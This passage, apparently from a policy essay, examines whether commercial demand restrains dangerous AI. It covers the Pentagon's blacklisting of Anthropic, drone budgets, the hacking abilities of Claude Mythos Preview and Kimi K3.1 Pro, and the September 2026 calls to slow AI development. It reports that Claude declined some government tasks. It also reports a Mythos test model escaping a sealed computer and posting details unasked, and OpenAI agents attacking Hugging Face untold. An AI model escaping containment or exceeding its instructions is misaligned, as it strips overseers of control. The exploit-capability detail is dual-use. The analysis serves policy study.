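The contract's wording on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's summary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon admitted he had rushed the agreement, and the two sides amended it. The revised contract forbids using OpenAI's technology to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, so this clause may rule out very little. OpenAI has said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes to them could not loosen it.

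AP reported that it was unclear why the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's limits but not Anthropic's. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's limits mostly repeated rules the Pentagon already had. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* quotes a senior official, Jeremy Lewin, as saying the agreement started from the same "all lawful use" principle that xAI had accepted.

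### Punishing the supplier

On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The label is meant to protect government systems from sabotage by adversaries, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company before.

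The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's projected revenue for 2026, which AP put at $14 billion. But many of Anthropic's other customers also sell to the military, and Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

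The government used Anthropic's customers to put pressure on the company for being cautious. People who expect commercial demand to hold back dangerous AI usually assume that cautious customers will put pressure on reckless developers instead. Large sales made it easier for Anthropic to refuse the contract, but they also gave it more to lose when the government retaliated.

### The court rulings

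Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in late March, and the administration appealed (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Lin ruled in full on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no proper chance to respond, and had broken the law Hegseth relied on in that case. She struck down the designation he had made under that law and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

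The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use.

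Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government had produced no evidence to the contrary. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government was also discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

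The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the second designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It considered the financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

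The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a model with built-in restrictions might fail at a critical moment. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users. Lin had looked at one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But the majority concluded that the president and the secretary should weigh such risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

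On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the surviving label keeps Claude out of military systems, while Lin's ruling, which was still in force when the appeals court decided, protects Anthropic's other business.

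The Pentagon can buy elsewhere whatever the outcome, but the outcome will affect how much the next company stands to lose by refusing. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic never disputed this. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier.

### The effect of Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon had replacements for Claude by the end of the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, and it has reportedly since made further agreements with companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Replacing Claude may still have been slow and expensive, because contractors had built it into their products. But one company's refusal is unlikely to keep an army from getting general-purpose AI when several rivals sell something similar.

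The more suppliers a buyer can approach, the more likely it is to find one that will agree. If four suppliers each have an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, and they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent, so the buyer will probably find a willing supplier. Real companies influence each other, though. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which may make their employers more hesitant, but the punishment of Anthropic may make those companies more compliant.

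There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for the two purposes Anthropic excluded, and it might never have done so even if Anthropic had agreed. The closest known project is a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, in which OpenAI and xAI are taking part. OpenAI's models will translate spoken commands into digital instructions, so a person still gives the orders.

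A large language model may not be the most important part of an autonomous weapon. A small drone that must recognise tanks needs fast image-recognition software that runs on a cheap chip, and many companies can make software like that. A language-model company's refusal would not stop others from building such a drone.

Claude also had plenty of customers, so the dispute is not a case of a technology that lacked a market. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and Anthropic's refusal both suggest instead that a state can replace a supplier that objects, at least when other companies have similar technology. A refusal would matter much more if only one company could build the technology.

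### Money for drones

The Pentagon plans to spend far more on drones than it has offered AI companies for their models. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. The Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027 but needs Congress to pass legislation, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

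Two weeks later Hegseth said he wanted about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority, when most bills need 60 of its 100 votes. He expected the military to have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and eventually millions. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, distinguishes this money from the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes for a programme called Drone Dominance:

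| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and staff | $4.3 billion |

Much of this money would not pay for weapons that choose their own targets. More than a quarter is for defence against drones, and only about 8 per cent is for "collaborative autonomy". In a separate announcement, the army promised about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, many will probably need a human pilot.

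Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the new command's start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill whose passage is in doubt. Senior Republicans on the Senate committee that allocates spending had already cast doubt on such a bill in June, according to Novelly (2026) in *‘A terrible risk’*. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

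Michael said in June that the Pentagon would in that case consider cutting expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones, although it would have to buy fewer and move more slowly (Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). A military funder can protect a favoured programme from a budget cut by making other programmes absorb it. In the 1980s, DARPA's leaders did the opposite and protected other projects at the expense of AI.

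### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has stronger reasons than the United States to want autonomous weapons. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and software that guides the last part of the flight can continue the attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

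Yet by her figures Ukraine bought only about 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, roughly 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it made that year. A person still chose the target in most of these. The share has probably grown since, but the 2024 figure shows that even an army at war, with a very strong motive and no need for private customers, may adopt autonomy slowly. Even when a state pays for a technology, it may not become cheap or reliable straight away.

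### Whether Congress is a firmer limit

Unlike a weak market, a legislature can refuse to fund a government project, as Congress did when it ended the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and can pass a law that applies to every supplier. Because the Pentagon insists on "all lawful uses", a law against a particular use would narrow all of its AI contracts at once, including those with companies that never asked for limits. A law against the two uses Anthropic excludes would apply even if Anthropic dropped its exceptions.

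Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on the military use of this kind of AI. It disagrees with the administration mostly about how to pay for drones, and less about whether to have them. The White House had wanted to fund nearly $69 billion of priorities, including drones, through reconciliation, but in November the Senate's draft spending bill moved that money into the ordinary defence budget. Senators had also proposed a command for robot warfare in June, more than three months before Hegseth announced his, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

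The same senators are willing to refuse some requests. Their draft bill made deep cuts to the $17 billion that Trump wanted for Golden Dome, a missile defence system (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). So Congress can limit weapons more firmly than the market can, but only those that enough of its members oppose. Its restrictions may not last either, since the 1970 rule against defence research without a direct military use lasted only a year.

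## Hacking ability in general-purpose AI models

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was much better than earlier Claude models at finding flaws in software and using them to break into computers. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this.

If that is right, Mythos Preview is a real case like the earlier hypothetical example, in which customers paid for a model that writes software and a dangerous capability emerged as a by-product.

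### How better programming leads to hacking

Companies pay for general-purpose models that can write and repair programs. To repair a program, a model has to read the code, predict what it will do with unusual input, run it to check, and try again if the prediction was wrong. A security flaw is a bug that an attacker can use, so a model can look for one in much the same way as any other bug. Building an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, also requires planning many steps and continuing after failures. Customers want that persistence too, because it lets them give models long programming jobs.

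Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's hacking ability emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

Outsiders cannot check this account from what Anthropic has published about the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. The model then went through further training to make it a well-behaved assistant. This description is too general to show how much security material the model was trained on. A company can also include security exercises in its programming data without meaning to teach hacking, so the word "explicitly" does not rule out that the model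 was trained on such exercises.

### How good Mythos Preview was

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then, on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox web browser. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Those 181 successes were not all different break-ins, however. In the version of this test that the System Card describes, nearly every successful run used the same two flaws, and the browser was running without some of its usual defences.

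The model also found previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Only a rich organisation can afford to train a frontier model, but a small criminal group could afford to use one at these prices.

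Independent testers also found a large improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already moving fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them on building exploits, and put the model about seven months (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months) ahead of the trend since early 2025.

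Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 average, but these organisations may simply have spent more on looking. The volunteers who maintain curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms.

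### Withholding a model that already exists

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Its voluntary safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the decision. They were most concerned that the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

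Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote.

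Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release a comparable model only to a small set of companies.

None of this kept Anthropic from building or using Mythos Preview. By the time of the announcement, it had been using the model inside the company for six weeks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff using the model heavily for programming and for producing data, often with little supervision. They also used it in training other models. In a survey, technical staff estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. A developer can therefore have good reason to build a model that it doesn't sell.

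Some dangers also begin before a model goes on sale. In one test, a researcher told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message, and it did both. Without being asked, it then posted details of what it had done on several public websites. Anthropic had already been using this version internally. The company also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security procedures while developing the model. It judged the risk of serious harm from the model acting on its own to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

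Withholding the model still reduced the danger from hackers, since that danger grows with the number of people who can use it. It also gave software makers some time to make repairs. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, and attackers with access to it could have exploited them. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they think attackers could benefit more at first if companies release the models carelessly.

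The protection was meant to be temporary, as Anthropic's stated goal was to let customers use models this capable on a large scale once it had better safeguards. In June it released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking, though Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes extending access to that model carefully too.

For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block requests for things with almost no innocent use, such as self-spreading malicious programs. It also planned to block most requests to build exploits, although some of those come from legitimate security work. In October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to have fewer of their requests blocked. These measures limit who can use the ability but don't remove it from the model, so anyone who stole the model's files might be able to use it without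 the safeguards.

Anthropic had a product that companies would pay for, but it chose to turn most of them away, at least for a time. None of these limits came from a lack of commercial demand, and strong demand gives Anthropic a reason to reverse its decision.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to remove some of the hacking ability itself. On 23 October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the model's weights, the values a model learns in training, by 4 November. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers. Moonshot cannot monitor their use, block their requests or take the model back, so Anthropic's method of selecting and monitoring users would not work.

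According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training its predecessor, Kimi K3, much more on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the exercises that rewarded the model for correct solutions. It then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

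To measure the effect, the company tested the model on building exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

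The score rose by 47.7 percentage points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.2 points without the cuts, so about five sixths of the improvement remained. The cuts look more effective if one counts failures, because the released model failed on twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one. But the released model's score of 81 per cent is still very high for a model meant for public download. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was also good at hacking. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found that it outperformed the open model that had been best in June.

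These figures are better evidence than Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview that hacking ability can be a by-product of other work, because Moonshot trained the same model with and without the security data. Some of the ability came from that data, so it was only partly a by-product. Most of the improvement seems to have come from elsewhere, and general programming practice is the obvious candidate.

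The experiment has limits, though. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. Its filter may have missed some security material, which would make the by-product look larger than it was. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, and the model had probably learned a good deal about security before then. Filtering every stage might remove more of the ability, but it would also risk removing knowledge that programmers need to write secure software.

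It is hard to tell how much the cuts hurt Moonshot commercially. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 per cent. The filtered model was still competitive, but these scores do not show whether an unfiltered one would have done better. Moonshot may also lose some customers who want a model to test their own defences and who can instead download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the hacking test.

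Moonshot said it didn't want an open model to advance what AI can do in hacking. By its account, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Keeping open models behind closed ones gives some protection, but it allows more dangerous open models each time the closed ones improve. Removing more of the model's hacking ability would probably have weakened the programming skill Moonshot was selling.

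### Security testing is also a business

One objection is that hacking ability has always had customers. Companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and several of Anthropic's partners sell security services. Mozilla included 271 fixes from its work with Mythos Preview in one monthly release of Firefox, more than 20 times its usual number. Even the ability to build exploits helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms.

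The objection is correct, so Mythos Preview is not evidence of what happens to a capability that nobody wants to buy. Anthropic could have found a commercial reason to train a model to hack if it had needed one. Criminals would pay for the capability too. Anthropic mentions an estimate that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, though the true figure is hard to know.

A lack of demand for harmful hacking doesn't keep customers from funding the capability, because attacking a network and defending one depend on the same skill. A bank that pays for help defending its network doesn't want to make attacks on hospitals easier, but its money supports a model that can do both.

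The security market may not have been necessary for AI models to become good at hacking. Moonshot's filtered model improved greatly at building exploits even though the company had removed the data most useful to security customers. Without those customers, companies would still have wanted models that were better at programming, and much of the hacking ability would probably have come with that.

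### Knowledge about biological weapons

Biology is a stricter test of whether a lack of commercial demand stops dangerous capabilities from being built, because security companies will pay for exploits but almost no private customer will pay for help with a biological weapon. Many customers want a model that can summarise scientific papers, plan experiments and design useful proteins, though, and some of the knowledge those tasks require also applies to weapons.

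Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for this danger and reported the results in the System Card. Specialists who questioned the model found it very good at combining published knowledge from different fields. It was also the first model to come close to leading experts on a test of designing biological sequences and predicting how well they would work. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether the model would significantly help people with only basic scientific training make known weapons. It concluded that the model might save even experts substantial time.

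Mythos Preview was much weaker at anything that required a new approach. It tended to overcomplicate plans and was poor at telling practical ideas from impractical ones. In one Anthropic trial, people with doctorates in biology used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical faults. The model did no better when it worked alone, while specialists consistently produced largely workable plans. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet significantly help a team with moderate resources and expert support create a new weapon far worse than covid.

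A model can find a software flaw, build an exploit and test it entirely on a computer, but somebody who wants a biological weapon also has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, much of which people learn only by practice. So although the by-product mechanism does seem to extend to biology, it has so far produced knowledge useful to an attacker and not the full ability to make a weapon.

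Anthropic nevertheless strengthened its safeguards. It gave Mythos Preview improved classifiers, programs that block dangerous biological content in conversations as it appears, and controlled who could get an exemption. For the Glasswing partners, similar programs monitored for hacking misuse but blocked nothing, because the partners needed the model's full ability to do their work.

The lack of customers for help with biological weapons probably made that help easier to restrict. Anthropic loses almost no sales by refusing it, although some legitimate researchers will run into the restrictions. Refusing to build exploits would have made Mythos Preview far less useful to the companies it was meant for. The model still has the dangerous biological knowledge, even without a market for it. Restrictions therefore give some protection while the developer controls access to the model, but very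 little once anyone can download it.

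## AI laboratories that spend ahead of their revenue

Hacking ability may have added little to the cost of Claude Mythos Preview, but someone still had to pay for the model. A lack of commercial demand is most likely to stop dangerous AI capabilities by leaving developers without the money to build a model at all. A frontier model now costs far more than a research council or a philanthropist can usually afford, so few others could replace customers and investors if they stopped paying.

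### What frontier models cost

Training GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost at least $4.6 million. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and a year later Dario Amodei said companies were already training models that cost about $1 billion. The three figures may not include the same expenses, but that alone could not explain a rise of about two hundredfold in four years.

Companies rarely publish what their latest models cost, so the best current guide is what a whole laboratory spends. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew in the third quarter of 2026 even though its revenue rose by about half. Adding the loss to the revenue gives a rough figure for its costs:

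| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay for the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Without that pay, OpenAI spends about $227 million a day. Over six months, this is roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $40 billion in today's prices. Part of the money pays for running models for customers, an expense that a laboratory without customers would not have.

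Data centres cost even more. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta forecast that they would together spend roughly $500 billion that year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

Private investment in American AI companies reached $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, while the US government was spending only about $3 billion a year on civilian AI research. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear energy, where the government built the weapons first and private companies followed about a decade later. In AI, private companies are leading while researchers are still discovering what the technology can do. Frontier AI is therefore more exposed to a loss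 of commercial funding than any of the military programmes described earlier.

### Paying for future sales

More than 100 million people pay for OpenAI's products, and its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). But its revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs, and it relies on investors for the rest. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the same three months, though it counts sales through its cloud partners more generously than OpenAI does.

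Those investors are paying for sales they expect in the future. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue at the end of September. A steady yearly profit of *P* is worth *P*/*r* to an investor who wants a yearly return of *r*. If investors want 10 per cent, OpenAI would have to make $125 billion a year, forever, to be worth $1.25 trillion. If it made no profit for the first five years, it would need about $200 billion a year after that. Nearly all of the valuation therefore depends on customers and prices that OpenAI doesn't have yet.

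Safe Superintelligence is a more extreme case. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started the company with two colleagues in June 2024. They said their first product would be a safe AI far more intelligent than people, and that they would sell nothing before then. Investors reportedly put in $1 billion that September and another $2 billion by April 2025, when they valued the company at $32 billion even though it had no product to sell.

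Such a bet can make sense even to an investor who thinks they will probably lose the money. Suppose Safe Superintelligence has a 95 per cent chance of ending up worthless and a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $640 billion, about half the valuation OpenAI was seeking in 2026. Its valuation is then fair, ignoring the wait for a return.

The founders presented the lack of sales as good for safety, because it would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. It also means that no customer can refuse to buy an early version that behaves badly. But $3 billion would cover OpenAI's costs for only about two weeks. Investors may give a famous scientist a few billion dollars without asking for a product, but they are much less likely to fund spending on OpenAI's scale without seeing any sales.

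Investors' expectations could change before any customer leaves. In October OpenAI reported a yearly revenue rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, and Landymore writes that this added to speculation about a financial bubble. Higher interest rates could also lower valuations. If investors wanted a 12 per cent return instead of 10, the same $125 billion a year would be worth only about $1.04 trillion.

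Customers might also decide that they don't need the best model. Gertz and Kilcrease are unsure how much of the market will go to cheap AI that is merely good enough. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with other companies leading the frontier. This is easier for them to say because both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. If their customers were also comfortable without the best models, frontier development would lose funding even while AI as a whole sold well.

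A loss of confidence would reduce funding for all frontier research, dangerous or not. It would therefore restrict more research than the scenario most people have in mind, in which customers reject a particular dangerous product and the rest of the industry carries on.

### Work without a direct customer

Laboratories use their models in some ways that bring in no money directly. Gertz and Kilcrease count a company's internal use of its own AI as one of four markets for AI companies, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious buyers, which gives a developer selling to them some reason to make its models safe. The developer faces no such pressure over a model it uses only internally, and outsiders may not know what that model can do. Gertz and Kilcrease want governments to require companies to disclose the most serious risks from internal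 use.

The most important internal use may be AI research itself. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, a model can be very valuable to its developer even if nobody buys it. The laboratory then doesn't need a buyer for each model, but it still depends on customers and investors, since it expects to sell something eventually and somebody must pay for the chips until then.

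Mathematics is further from any market. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge said that he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

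The proof had no prospective buyers. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a $1 million prize for one since 2000, but OpenAI spends about that much in six minutes.

Prestige is an obvious motive, as it was for AlphaGo. People had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and only one company could be first. The proof was also good marketing for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, because a customer with a hard programming problem may reasonably prefer a model that has solved a harder problem. Mathematics is also an unusually good test of general ability. A proof can require thousands of steps that depend on one another, and a computer can check each one, so nobody has to rely on a human judge who might be impressed by a confident mistake.

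All three motives probably played a part, but a loss of customers would affect them differently. Marketing would no longer have a purpose, but a laboratory would still want good tests for as long as it was developing models, and prestige might appeal to a government or a billionaire at any time. But the cost matters more than the motive. A company that has already trained a model to write software can try it on a famous theorem for the price of running it. Customers for software pay for most of the mathematics, just as they paid for most of the hacking ability.

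### What the companies promised in September

In September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories said they wanted to slow down, although their products were selling well. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the growing role of AI in building AI. The other was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

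Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. What they committed to was much narrower than what they endorsed:

| Proposal | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed to it, and Altman said OpenAI would follow |
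| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies | Proposed, partly dependent on government help |
| Agreements with China and other authoritarian states | Proposed |

Amodei wanted companies to slow down, which he called pacing, enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He wrote that this did not mean halting training. Altman said progress should be slower than it could be but would still be rapid. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the companies would keep control of outside auditing until they settled the details and made them public.

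David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know the proposals were an attempt to win favourable regulation or influence the election. The challenge was fair, because a company that thinks its own speed is dangerous can slow down. But each company had good reason to fear that a rival would overtake it. Amodei argued that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

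By November, the outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include a limit on how fast AI could improve itself. He also called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing toward superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same.

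### How investors reacted

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, Nvidia's shares closed down 3.3 per cent, and those of the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5 per cent (The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026)). Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 per cent in Tokyo (凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026)).

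The market as a whole barely moved. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 0.48 per cent. Some of that fall may have had other causes, since oil prices were climbing and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

Shares in the companies that buy the chips did better than shares in those that sell them. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all rose that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that if progress slowed, the big technology companies could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with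 much more cash.

Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training. The share prices are therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to such an announcement, but they suggest that some investors would welcome less spending on the frontier, as long as existing products kept selling.

*Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (Dayen, 2026) argues that slowing down is in the laboratories' own financial interest. Siegler had already noted in August that cynics saw talk of pacing as a way to control wild spending before the companies went public. This is the closest the episode comes to commercial pressure limiting development, with companies slowing because the next model costs more than they can comfortably pay. That motive is hard to separate from the safety reasons they gave. OpenAI postponed its public listing to 2027, which Altman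 attributed to the amount of safety work it had to do, and a company that only wanted money would have had a reason to list sooner. Two months later OpenAI was still able to seek investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so calling for caution had evidently not ruined its standing with investors.

### Whether the United States could afford to slow down

Amodei's limit on pacing assumes that the American lead is a matter of months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in computing power matters more, and estimates that the US has about nine times as much as China. He uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use AI.

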